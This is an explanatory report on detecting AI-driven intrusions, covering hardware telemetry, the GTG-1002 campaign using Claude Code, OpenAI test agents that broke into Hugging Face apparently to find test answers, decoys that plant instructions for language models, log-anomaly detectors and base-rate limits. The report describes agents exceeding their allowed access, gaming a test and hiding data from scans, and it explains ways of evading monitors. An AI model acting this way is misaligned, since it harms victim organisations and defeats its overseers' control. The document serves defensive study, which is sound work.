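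| Tanana | Built-in counters | Mining from other programs | Found 8 of 10 miners; flagged 1 of 5 harmless programs | No |
| Xiao and colleagues | Magnetic sensor outside the case | Mining from other programs | 98.6% detection; under 0.7% false positives | None listed |

All five results come from tests in which the researchers chose the mix of workloads. But in a company with very few infected machines, even a 98% accurate classifier would mostly raise false alarms.

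### Can a defender trust readings from a compromised machine?

A reading from a built-in counter passes through several pieces of software before it reaches the security team. The GPU's driver reads the sensor, a library makes the value available to other programs, and a monitoring program sends it to a central log. An intruder who has taken full control of the machine can interfere with this software. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that such an intruder could forge the readings or replay old ones from an innocent workload.

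Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results hold only if nobody tampers with the counters. They say a dependable system would need three protections: the hardware must protect the path by which the monitor reads the counters, the machine must sign the readings so that nobody can replace them on the way, and the machine must verify that the monitoring software is unaltered. They propose these for regulated data centres, and few companies are likely to have all three on their office PCs.

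Built-in counters are still useful against an intruder who hasn't gained full control, or who hasn't thought about them. Readings the machine sent to a central log before the intruder took over also remain trustworthy. A machine that suddenly stops sending readings is worth investigating, although a crashed driver could have the same effect.

A second, independent measurement makes false readings easier to notice. Many servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the hardware without relying on the main operating system. Luo and colleagues compared its readings of CPU power with those from the operating system and found they differed by 0.1% to 0.6%. A much larger gap on a similar server would suggest that one of the readings was wrong. An intruder may be able to reach the controller too, so the organisation has to secure it separately.

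A power meter at the wall socket is harder for a remote intruder to influence. Rahman and Tajdari attached one to a desktop PC for 49 of their workloads. For ordinary workloads, power at the wall was roughly 0.97 times the GPU's reading plus 76 watts for the rest of the computer. This estimate was typically off by 38 watts, so a meter like this could expose a hidden GPU load of 300 watts, but probably not a small model that added 20. The meter also measures the CPU's share, which GPU counters leave out. In the server that Luo and colleagues tested, the GPUs accounted for only 55% to 59% of total power.

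Tanana points out that external sensors are hard to install on remote servers and that monitoring a whole company would require a network of them. They also measure the whole machine, so their readings don't show which process is responsible for the load. An organisation might reasonably install them on its few large GPU servers, where it can also compare the readings with its job schedule, and rely on endpoint records for everything else.

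### Laptops and ordinary processors

Nearly all these experiments used separate GPUs, most of them from NVIDIA. Many office machines have no separate GPU, so a small model runs on the CPU, on a graphics unit built into the same chip, or on a neural processing unit (NPU), a low-power chip for AI that some newer laptops include. An attacker may also find a model already installed on these machines with the browser or operating system.

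Two findings suggest that results may be weaker there. When Rahman and Tajdari trained and tested a separate classifier for each GPU model, the lowest accuracy, 95.1%, was on their only laptop. Wang and colleagues ran a model on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. Memory bandwidth limited the model even during parts of the reading phase, so the two phases were less distinct than on a data-centre GPU.

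CPU load is a particularly poor clue because almost everything on a computer uses the CPU. A web page, a virus scan or a software update can keep it busy for longer than a small model needs to write a short reply. Built-in graphics units and NPUs usually share the computer's main memory, so there may be no separate GPU memory reading to show that a model is loaded. NPUs are also designed to draw little power. NPU activity could in principle be quite informative because few programs use an NPU, but none of these experiments tried to detect a language model running on one.

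### The same load for any purpose

Defenders can at best use hardware readings to identify the kind of work a machine is doing, such as training, mining or inference, but not its purpose. The energy a model uses depends on how much it writes and hardly at all on the content. Wang and colleagues found that the energy used for a reply grew almost exactly in proportion to its length. Luo and colleagues found that switching on extended reasoning changed the energy per token by less than 1%, although the model wrote many more tokens.

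If a developer asks a local model to fix a login script and an intruder asks it to steal a password, the two replies can be equally long and take the same amount of power to generate. The machine then runs different commands in each case.

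## Does an AI-driven intrusion behave differently from a human one?

An AI-driven intrusion plausibly behaves differently from a human one, but most of the differences are signs of automation in general, and companies run a great deal of automation for ordinary reasons. A model works faster than a person, does many things at once, runs around the clock, retries failed steps with small changes, and sometimes makes things up. Two large intrusions showed most of these signs.

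### An espionage campaign, seen by the model's provider

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

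People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting to a real break-in, using stolen passwords, and deciding what data to take. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work but doesn't explain how it calculated this. In one example, the model spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the result. In another, the model spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data from a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on the task. If the shortest model times go with the shortest human times, and the longest with the longest, people accounted for about 3 to 5% of the total time in these examples.

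At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second. Anthropic considers this proof that the model was working autonomously rather than advising a person. Anthropic also saw that the model took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was sifting through stolen files rather than explaining them to someone. A victim can't compare the model's input and output unless the attacker uses a model server that the victim owns and logs.

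The model's output also contained mistakes, including passwords that didn't work and public information presented as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic doesn't describe how these errors appeared in the victims' logs, and gives no addresses or file hashes that another company could search for. The group relied mainly on freely available security testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, so much of the activity may have looked to a victim like an ordinary penetration test that it hadn't commissioned.

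### Four and a half days in July

The second intrusion has better documentation from the victim. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to their test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploaded data. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of servers) over a weekend.

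Hugging Face already used a language model to sort its security telemetry and separate likely attacks from everyday noise. No single record was conclusive, and the alarm came from correlating several. Anzenna, a security company that analysed Hugging Face's later technical timeline, says the signals came from several layers, including live monitoring of running programs and the central system that collects logs. Hugging Face's own disclosure contradicts the claim in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* that correlation was missing. The failure came after the alarm, when, according to Anzenna, the system didn't rate the alert as critical and so never paged the person on call. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

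Hugging Face has not said when the alert first fired, so it is unclear how long detection took. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agent spent about two and a half days inside the company. The agent's last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut its network access. Detection therefore took at most about two and a half days, and an alert may have gone unread for part of that time.

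When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had concluded that the attacker was an autonomous agent, probably built on a framework for security research. It didn't know which model the agent used, or whether that model was open-weight or ran on a commercial service. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew yet that the agent was OpenAI's. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI was also affected. On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident, so the agent was identified through the credentials rather than its behaviour.

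Much of what Hugging Face knows about the attack comes from the agent's own logs, which most victims would never have. According to the timeline's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators retrieved some of these logs from an outside machine the agent had used as a base. They matched the logs to Hugging Face's records and reconstructed about 17,600 actions. The agent had encoded its data, so a simple text scan found only about a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually recovered.

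The investigators also used a model to read the logs, which took hours instead of days. Commercial models refused much of the work because it involved real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware. For a while, a legitimate model server inside the victim's network was therefore receiving prompts full of attack commands.

### Speed, parallel work and night shifts

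According to noze, the agent performed 7,677 of the reconstructed actions on Saturday 11 July, the busiest day. That is roughly one every 11 seconds on average, which a small team of people could match and a simple script could easily exceed. The agent may have worked faster in short bursts. Not every action touched Hugging Face's systems, so the rate in the company's own logs would be lower.

Speed alone does not show that an AI is driving an intrusion. No person working by hand could match GTG-1002's several operations per second, but a vulnerability scanner or a backup job could. In May 2026, the security company Sysdig observed an intrusion in which it judged that an AI agent led the work after the break-in. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* reports that the intruder went from a public notebook server to a stolen database in under an hour, using 11 internet addresses. A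 person with a well-prepared script might have been just as fast.

The time between commands may be more informative than their number. A script can send its next command within milliseconds, while a person needs time to read and type. A model often takes between one second and a minute to reply. A long series of varied commands with gaps of this length would be a reasonable sign of an agent, though an employee's coding assistant would produce the same pattern. None of the reports on these intrusions gives the gaps between commands, so they don't show whether AI-driven intrusions follow this pattern.

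Parallel activity is similarly limited as evidence of an AI-driven intrusion. The GTG-1002 operators ran the model against several targets at once, keeping a separate context for each, but one victim can't observe attacks on the others. Within a single network, the clearest sign is one account doing different things on many machines simultaneously. At Hugging Face, one shared credential gave the agent administrator rights on two clusters within a second, according to Anzenna. But deployment and monitoring tools also routinely log in to many machines at once.

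Activity at night or through a weekend is even weaker evidence. The security training organisation SANS warns that an attacker like the one at Hugging Face doesn't pause between phases or tire of failed attempts, whereas most incident response plans assume that it will. But that attacker's daily actions fell from 3,779 on 9 July to 1,135 the next day, before peaking on the 11th. GTG-1002's agents had to wait for people to approve their next steps, so their activity could still follow office hours somewhere in the world. Companies also schedule backups, updates and scans for the night. An unusual hour is stronger evidence when the account belongs to a person, such as a payroll clerk who has never logged in at 4 a.m. before.

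### Failed attempts and invented details

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the agent's actions at Hugging Face failed. According to Anzenna, the agent kept returning to earlier leads and rebuilt its tools from scratch in each new working environment. The Toronto worm also made many unsuccessful attempts. Defenders might therefore look for long series of similar failed actions.

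Failure alone is a poor sign of an AI-driven intrusion, since a service with an expired password can fail every minute for a month. A model may stand out because it changes its attempts in response to the errors, whereas a password-guessing program sends the same request with a different password each time. When a filter at Hugging Face rejected the agent's requests to outside addresses, the agent had the same service read local files instead. A skilled human intruder would also adapt like this, but with fewer tries. A developer repairing a broken deployment, with or without a coding assistant, also leaves a series of slightly different errors.

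Invented details might be a more specific sign of a language model. A model can produce a file name, address or password that looks right for the organisation but has never existed there. If it tries to use one, the attempt may appear in a log. GTG-1002 is the best evidence that such errors happen in real intrusions, and SANS also warns that an AI attacker may leave evidence it partly invented. But neither Anthropic nor Hugging Face has published a count of requests for things that didn't exist, so nobody can estimate from these cases how often a defender would find one.

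Requests for things that don't exist often have harmless explanations. Web scanners request thousands of pages to find out which ones exist, and old scripts look for files that have moved. A request for a plausible but unknown server, such as "finance-backup-02", is harder to explain this way, but confirming that the server never existed requires a reliable record of every server the company has ever had. Even then, the request might come from an employee's coding assistant, since those also invent names.

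| Sign in the logs | Evidence from real intrusions | Ordinary activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast commands | GTG-1002, several operations per second at peak | Scanners, backup jobs |
| Gaps that fit a model's writing speed | None published | Coding assistants |
| One account active in many places | Hugging Face, two clusters within a second | Deployment and monitoring tools |
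| Activity at all hours | Hugging Face, over a weekend | Scheduled jobs, staff in other time zones |
| Failed attempts that vary | Hugging Face, after a filter blocked the agent | Developers repairing software |
| Invented names or passwords | GTG-1002, as recorded by the provider | Web scanners, outdated scripts, coding assistants |

A defender can avoid much of this uncertainty by looking for harmful actions instead of a machine-like style. Anzenna lists several events that could have exposed the Hugging Face intrusion, including the use of a server's credentials from an outside address, a program requesting access tokens for accounts that weren't its own, and the creation of a container with full control over its host machine. These would be just as alarming if a person had caused them. Elastic, which sells detection software, says its existing rules look for the kinds of behaviour in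 this attack. The claim is believable because the individual techniques were familiar, though Elastic has an obvious interest in making it.

Rules of this kind also have a gap. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agent made every destructive call to the company's cloud service in a test mode, which simulates an action without performing it. Simulated calls cause no outage for staff to notice, so the company has to log and review them as well as real ones.

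### Decoys that test for a model

A honeypot is a decoy system with no real use that a defender sets up for intruders to find. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do, adapted the idea to AI attackers in 2024. Its honeypot imitated a server that accepts logins over SSH, the usual way to control a remote Linux machine. It included instructions for language models in the text it sent to visitors and measured how quickly the visitors responded.

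Testing whether an intruder follows a planted instruction is more useful when combined with timing the response. Suppose a decoy's welcome message includes an instruction to enter a specific meaningless command. An ordinary attack script ignores the message because it doesn't interpret text. A person may understand the instruction but has little reason to follow it, and would need several seconds to read it and type the command. A model may quickly follow the instruction as if it were part of its task. A quick, correct response is therefore much better evidence of a model than speed alone.

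A visitor that ignores the decoy's instruction may still be a model, because developers train models not to follow instructions that appear in files and web pages, and the program around a model can filter its input. A correct response doesn't prove that a model is directing the attack, since a human attacker could be pasting the decoy's output into a chatbot.

A decoy that poses as a model server, like Symantec's, gives firmer evidence than timing because it receives the attackers' prompts. It only works on attackers who are looking for someone else's model to use.

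Inside a company's network, a decoy is useful even if it can't distinguish an AI from a human intruder. No employee needs to log in to it, so almost any login deserves attention. The main exceptions are the company's own scanners, which the security team can list in advance, and perhaps an employee's AI agent acting outside its task. SANS recommends using decoys liberally, noting that the scouting in the Hugging Face case showed up as low-confidence probes. Planted fake passwords could also help, since GTG-1002's model systematically tried the credentials it found against every system it could reach and would probably have tried a fake one.

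### Scoring a log entry by how predictable it is

Decoys detect only the intruders who touch them. Anomaly detectors cover the rest of the network's records, and some now use a language model to judge whether a log entry is unusual. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPTAIN, a detector of this type designed for long, slow intrusions where very few of the recorded events belong to the attack.

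A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the model has learned from a company's normal logs, it should give high probabilities to the tokens in a routine entry and low ones to those in a strange entry. CAPTAIN combines the probabilities into a score called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of log p(token))

T is the number of tokens in the entry, and p(token) is the probability the model gave each token, based on the earlier tokens and recent log history. If an entry has four tokens and the model gave each a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If the last token instead had a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would be about 9.5. CAPTAIN flags entries whose score is above a chosen threshold.

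Because the formula takes an average, one odd token has less effect in a long entry. In an entry of 40 tokens, with 39 at 0.5 and one at 0.001, the perplexity is only about 2.3. An unfamiliar file name in a long, routine entry could therefore go unnoticed.

CAPTAIN scores an entry in four steps:

1. It merges each event into one line of text and converts the times to a common time zone, but otherwise leaves the log largely as it is.
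2. A small model, DistilBERT, converts the current entry and the preceding ones into numbers. A connecting network then picks out the parts of the history that are relevant to the current entry.
3. Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 600 million parameters, receives this summary and calculates the perplexity of the current entry.
4. A filter smooths the scores over time, so that a cluster of strange entries stands out more than a single one.

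The history matters because the same entry can be normal or odd depending on what came before it. A password change is routine after a call to the help desk, for example, but less so after 50 failed logins. The team trained this part of the system on harmless logs alone, so a company wouldn't need labelled attacks.

Otsu and colleagues chose small models so that the detector could run on each machine. Every protected machine would then have a legitimate language model in memory, running inference throughout the day, which would make an attacker's onsite model harder to find.

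Otsu and colleagues tested CAPTAIN on ATLAS, a public benchmark with ten sets of logs from Firefox, internet name lookups and Windows. They report that it is competitive with strong existing detectors and holds up better when nobody has carefully prepared the logs. They also found serious problems with earlier results on the same data. The files for AIRTAG, a leading detector, still contained the marks that show which entries are malicious, and one of its filters didn't work properly without them. The attacks also share a few names across all ten sets, such as "payload.exe", so a detector could do well by memorising them. The team removed the marks and changed the names in the training data.

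Even with these corrections, ATLAS can't show whether a detector recognises AI-driven attacks, because its labels only separate harmless entries from malicious ones. A model's commands might be harder to detect this way than a person's, because language models tend to write conventional text, which another language model may predict easily. The CAPTAIN tests don't settle this.

LogBERT, another language-model detector, has done badly in tests. *Next-Generation Cyberattack Detection with Large Language Models* (Chagna and Goldschmidt, 2026) reports its results on sets of 10,000 log samples with varying shares of attacks. With no attacks in the set, LogBERT was 99.5% accurate. With 2,000 attacks, it flagged 56 samples, none of them attacks. It still caught none when there were 8,000 attacks, but caught 3,418 when all 10,000 samples were attacks. A detector that judges each sample separately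 should catch a similar share of attacks in any mixture, so the test itself may have been faulty. The results still illustrate how a detector can be highly accurate on normal data and miss every attack.

### What can an alarm's explanation support?

A high perplexity shows that a log entry was hard to predict, but not why. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examined this problem in detectors meant to catch staff who misuse their access. It used data from CERT, a simulation of an organisation's activity logs with scripted misconduct. The detector turns each employee's day into text and scores it by the average surprise per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

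The score partly depended on who the employee was. Each day's text combined a record of what the employee did with a profile that included their place in the organisation and simulated personality. Angdembay found that the full score was higher for a day of misconduct than for a normal day 66% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Counting only the tokens that described behaviour raised this to 84%. The profile still influenced the result, because replacing it with another employee's made the trained model rate identical behaviour as more surprising. An employee with an unusual job could therefore trigger alarms while behaving normally.

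Some researchers try to explain an alarm by looking inside the model for patterns of neuron activity, called features, that are strongest on days of misconduct. Angdembay removed five such features, and the model then predicted behaviour slightly less well. But the effect, measured against a control change to five other features, was no greater on days of misconduct than on normal days. The features helped the model predict office activity in general, and there was no sign that they represented misconduct.

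The result depended heavily on the choice of control. Researchers isolate the effect of a set of features by comparing their removal with a change that is as similar as possible but leaves them in place. At least two standard measures of similarity exist, and they select different controls. Angdembay calculated how far the measure would have to shift for the apparent effect to vanish. In 33 of 34 runs, across seven language models, the required shift was at most 18% of the distance between the two standard measures. Shifts of that size in the least favourable direction removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it, while random shifts of the same size left most of it intact.

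These experiments involved simulated employees and no AI attackers, so they don't show how well such explanations would work on an agent's activity. They do give an analyst reason for caution when a detector labels an alarm "automated attacker" and explains the label by a feature inside the model. The label may reflect an unusual account or the group the developers chose for comparison. The commands in the log are better evidence, and the analyst can check them directly.

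## Why is a malicious model hard to tell from a legitimate one?

A malicious model is hard to tell from a legitimate one because both can be the same file, in the same runtime, driven by the same kind of agent program. An intruder's agent opens shells, reads stored passwords and downloads software, but so do developers' agents. Legitimate models are also far more common, so a detector that flagged every running model would raise mostly false alarms, even if it recognised models perfectly.

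### Behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis start with an easier problem, telling an agent from a program that uses no model. Suppose a script contacts a model service every few seconds and passes commands to a shell. If its author changes the address to that of PyPI, the public index of Python packages, the script becomes ordinary automation. It still starts the same processes, keeps the same kind of encrypted connection open and uses the same shell. Canale and Soulis call two such programs behavioural twins.

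Their argument has four steps:

1. The traces that a program p leaves consist of its behaviour, β(p), and its identities, ι(p). Identities are names, such as those of the product, its publisher and the remote service it contacts. Behaviour is everything else, including which process started which, what happened to files, and the number, timing and volume of connections.
2. Programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b).
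3. A detector f that reads only behaviour gets the same input from both, so f(a) = f(b).
4. If a is an agent and b isn't, the detector either misses a or wrongly flags b.

Canale and Soulis themselves call this trivial, but it matters because developers' machines run many programs that behave almost identically to an agent. The command "npm install", which adds packages to a JavaScript project, downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs their installation scripts in a shell. A code editor with a built-in terminal does something similar throughout the day.

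Names alone are not enough to identify a malicious program. A connection to OpenAI shows that a program uses a model, but a chat program that never runs a command makes the same connection. Canale and Soulis's detector therefore looks first for signs that a process uses a model, and then checks whether that process has started a shell.

The argument applies fully only to exact twins. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a detector with richer timing and volume features, such as how soon a command follows a model's reply, might separate real agents from automation, but they leave that test to future work. They also cite AgentPrint, a traffic-analysis method that achieved an F1 score of 0.866 in identifying which agent had produced a recording (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect).

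Better timing features wouldn't solve the harder problem of an onsite attacker model, though. An employee's coding assistant and an intruder's agent may both send prompts to the same copy of Ollama. Both are agents, and the runtime, model and port have the same names in both cases. Until the two agents start running different commands, β and ι can each be the same for both, and then no detector that relies on these traces can tell them apart.

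### Testing Agent Detector

Canale and Soulis built an open-source Windows program, Agent Detector, to test their approach. It scans a machine once an hour and compares what it finds with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for model services. It identifies a remote service from Windows' cache of recent name lookups, or from an address range that the provider reserves for its models. For a local model, it looks for the port that a model runtime usually uses or for a loaded inference library.

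The test used 12 synthetic agents, most of which contacted a real model service with an invalid key every few seconds and sent harmless commands to a shell. It also included three AI components that aren't agents by themselves, such as a script that calls a model but can't act on the reply. The nine harmless workloads were three behavioural twins, five developer tasks such as downloading or building software, and a loop of commands that had inherited a setting containing a model service's address. Canale and Soulis ran everything five times on one workstation.

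They compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods. One looked only for the names of known AI programs. Another flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The broadest rule flagged any program at all that did both. These are the results in the majority of runs, with an ordinary user's rights:

| Method | Agents caught, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | AI components flagged, of 3 |
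|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter with a connection and a shell | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Any program with a connection and a shell | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, as expected, but they also flagged "npm install". The broadest rule also flagged the code editor VS Code and the program that runs the Windows desktop, neither of which was a planned test case. Both behavioural rules missed the agent that used a local model, because it made no web connection. Agent Detector caught that agent in every run, but the model server was on Ollama's default port, which Agent Detector checks.

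Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. It caught two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs, and with administrator rights it caught 11 of 12 in most runs. With only 12 agents, even a perfect result is compatible with a true recall as low as 74%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

Canale and Soulis also corrected two rules after seeing the test cases, then reran the test. The first version wrongly flagged the loop with the inherited setting. The next version missed every agent whose provider used a shared content delivery network, because it looked up names in the cache incorrectly. Those five cases (the loop and four agents) therefore show only that the corrections work. They disclose this, and also that they scanned each agent within seconds of its start, when the evidence was freshest.

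### What the detector missed

Three further cases tested known weaknesses, and Agent Detector missed them all. One agent ran for five seconds and finished before the scan. Another reached its model through a relay that was neither in the catalogue nor in any setting the detector reads. The last ran inside WSL 2, a Windows feature that runs Linux in a virtual machine.

Agent Detector can also miss an agent because of when it scans. When a provider shares its addresses with unrelated websites, the detector can recognise the provider only while its name is in the machine's lookup cache, where it stays for one to five minutes. An agent that keeps a connection open doesn't need to look the name up again. In a separate experiment, 12 such connections stayed open for six minutes, and the detector couldn't attribute any of them after 295 seconds. An hourly scan would therefore usually miss an agent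 that had been connected for an hour. Providers with a reserved address range, such as Anthropic, don't cause this problem.

Agents that work in bursts are also hard to detect. Canale and Soulis scanned one such agent 40 times at random moments while it worked, and detected it in 15 scans (38%).

Continuous logging could close some of these gaps. Sysmon can record which process looked up a domain name, so a rule could flag any process that looks up a model service and then starts a shell, even if the process runs for only five seconds. Canale and Soulis suggest this but did not test it. The rule wouldn't help with an onsite attacker model, because a program that sends prompts to its own machine doesn't look up a model service's domain name.

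### Authorised or attacking?

Agent Detector looks for unapproved tools that staff use openly. Canale and Soulis did not design it to find tools that are deliberately hidden, because they think a detector on a machine can't win against a determined user with administrator rights. An intruder who gains those rights has the same advantage and more reason to hide. The test results therefore don't measure recall against a real attacker.

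The detector can help establish whether a model is authorised, but not whether it is attacking. It issues a warning if an analyst installs LM Studio without asking. If an intruder takes over a developer's approved coding assistant, which is more dangerous, it only lists an approved tool.

Agent Detector's response also suits honest staff. It shows the user a notice with the company's AI policy, which the user must acknowledge, and doesn't block anything. This is sensible when the user didn't know the rules. In an intrusion, the notice would appear to an employee who had done nothing, and might also alert the intruder. The acknowledgement wouldn't reassure an investigator much either, because, as Canale and Soulis point out, any program running under the user's account could write the record of it.

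Attacks are hard to detect by looking for harmful actions rather than checking authorisation, because legitimate coding agents increasingly perform the same actions. Sophos, a security company, examined a week of records from its Windows customers in June 2026 and found that agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex were setting off rules written for human intruders. Among other things, the agents decrypted passwords saved in browsers, listed the contents of Windows' password store, and wrote to the folder of programs that start automatically (The Hacker News, 2026). Access to credentials made up 56.2% of the agent activity that Sophos blocked, and running suspicious commands or programs made up 28.8% (*When Your Agent Looks Like an Attacker*, 2026).

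These are shares of blocked activity, so they don't show what fraction of coding agents set off an alarm. Sophos says the rules worked as designed, which seems fair, because a company may well want to stop a program from decrypting saved passwords, whoever asked it to. But an alarm is now weaker evidence of an intruder. The Hacker News notes that the same actions can come from a harmless agent, an attacker's agent, or an employee's agent that an attacker has hijacked.

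Defenders can't tell whether activity is malicious just from which program started it. Elastic describes a Mac on which shells started by Claude Code logged in to a remote address, opened a tunnel to the internet and set up a program to start automatically. Elastic considers alerts like this hard to investigate because the parent program is signed and used daily, but the programs it starts do what an intruder's would. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports an actual intrusion in May 2026, in which the attacker used a commercial coding assistant to coordinate about a dozen agents inside a customer's network.

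### How common is unapproved AI?

The number of false alarms depends on how many people have an innocent reason to run a model. Surveys suggest that unapproved AI use is common at work, but most of these surveys come from companies that could profit from that conclusion.

Deloitte, which sells consulting, found that 63% of British workers had used generative AI for work, according to ITPro's *Workers are so keen on using AI at work*. TechRadar's *I've just done about 2 weeks' work in an hour* gives the sample as 25,000 people and says that nearly a third of those who used generative AI, or about one in five of all the workers surveyed, did so without their employer's knowledge. Microsoft, which sells AI tools that companies can approve, found a much higher figure, with 71% of UK employees saying they had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, according to TechRadar's *What employee adoption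 of Shadow AI is telling the enterprise*.

The wording of the question probably explains much of the difference, since more people are likely to say yes to "have you ever used an unapproved tool?" than to "does your employer not know?" Other surveys cover rule-breaking. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of office workers admitted using banned tools in a survey by PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT operations. In a study of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, cited by Canale and Soulis, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies.

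Reports of shadow AI also vary with the respondent's job. *Sex av tio storbolag har skugg-AI* describes a poll by the Swedish business paper Dagens PS of just over 400 readers in decision-making jobs. Among chief executives and owners, 32% said shadow AI did or might occur in their company, compared with 52% of managers and specialists. A reader poll isn't a representative sample, but the gap suggests that a security team shouldn't rely on the chief executive's or owner's estimate.

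Most of these surveys cover any use of AI, and much of that use is through browser chatbots, which put no model on the company's machines. A more relevant study by Snyk, which sells security tools for developers, examined computers instead of asking people. It found that 43% of nearly 10,000 developer environments ran two or more AI coding tools, according to Canale and Soulis. But developers are a small part of most workforces, and many coding tools use a remote model. None of these figures measures the share of office machines that run a model locally.

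### Two attackers among 2,002 alarms

A hypothetical company illustrates why this share matters so much. It has 10,000 machines, of which 2,000 run a legitimate model and 2 run an onsite attacker model. These numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and most companies probably have fewer than 2 machines running an attacker model on most days.

Suppose the company has a perfect inference detector, which flags every machine that runs a model and no others. It raises 2,002 alarms, but only 2 are for malicious models, so its precision in detecting attacks is 0.1%. The other 2,000 alarms are for legitimate models, which the detector doesn't distinguish from malicious ones. Real GPU classifiers and file rules would do worse, because they also miss some models and flag some machines without one.

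This is an example of the base-rate problem, in which harmless cases produce most of the alarms because attacks are very rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) described the problem for computer security, using a hypothetical small network that recorded 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught both and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless events, about 66% of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% would be real.

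Axelsson also found that catching more attacks hardly improves precision. At the lower false positive rate, reducing recall from 100% to 70% lowered precision only from 66% to 58%. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) concludes that the problem remained more than two decades later and that researchers still had no clear idea how low the false alarm rate should be.

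The invented company could add a second signal and investigate only the machines that both signals flag. If the second signal catches 90% of attackers, flags 1% of legitimate model users, and is independent of the first, then on average 1.8 attackers' machines and 20 legitimate ones remain. That makes about 22 alarms, of which about 8% are real.

When the inference detector flags a machine, the odds that the machine belongs to an attacker are 2 to 2,000, or 1 to 1,000. The second signal is 90 times as common among attackers as among legitimate users (90% against 1%), so if the machine also shows that signal, the odds become 90 to 1,000, or about 1 to 11. To reach even odds, the company would need a second signal 1,000 times as common among attackers.

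| Second signal | Attackers' machines flagged, of 2 | Legitimate machines flagged, of 2,000 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2,000 | 0.1% |
| Catches 90%, flags 1% of legitimate users | 1.8 | 20 | 8% |
| Catches 100%, flags 1% | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| Catches 90%, flags 0.5% | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |
| Two such signals, each catching 90% and flagging 1% | 1.62 | 0.2 | 89% |

Halving the false positive rate helps far more than catching every attacker, as in Axelsson's example. The last row is the most attractive, but recall falls from 90% to 81% because each additional signal the company requires gives it another chance to miss an attacker. The row's figures also depend on the signals being independent, which is hard to achieve in practice.

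### When two signals are really one

Two signals are independent in this sense if legitimate machines that run a model are no more likely to set off the second signal than other legitimate machines. The company might easily get this wrong by testing a rule on all its machines and assuming the result also applies to those that run a model.

Suppose a rule about access to stored passwords flags 100 of the 10,000 machines, or 1%, and catches 90% of attackers. If the false alarms are unrelated to model use, about 20 of them come from the 2,000 machines with a legitimate model, and precision is 8% as before. But if coding agents cause nearly all of them, about 100 come from those machines, and precision falls to just under 2%. The rule still flags 1% of all machines, so a test across all machines wouldn't show the problem.

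In the worst case, the second signal also just detects inference. A company that has already found a model in a GPU's memory gains almost nothing by checking whether the GPU draws more power. All 2,000 legitimate machines would draw more power too, so precision would stay at 0.1%.

Elastic provides its customers with a rule that looks for endpoint alerts on programs started by an AI tool such as Claude, Cursor or Codex. It gives each match "critical" severity and a risk score of 99. Sophos's data suggest that coding agents set off such alerts during normal work. If so, the AI tool's involvement partly explains the alert and makes an intruder less likely, rather than being a second piece of evidence for an attack. The rule may still be valuable for finding hijacked assistants, but a score of 99 doesn't mean a 99% chance of an attack.

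Dependence between signals usually does less damage to recall. Suppose one signal catches 80% of attackers and the other 90%, and the company requires both. If the signals are independent, the pair catches 72%. If they are dependent, the pair still catches between 70% and 80%.

The best additional signals come from something other than the model itself. A coding agent may well read passwords, but it has little reason to log in to a decoy server or to use a server's credentials from outside the company. The machine's role also helps, because developers and receptionists have very different reasons to run a model on their computers. A list of approved models records what the organisation has allowed, which nobody could infer from the machine's behaviour.

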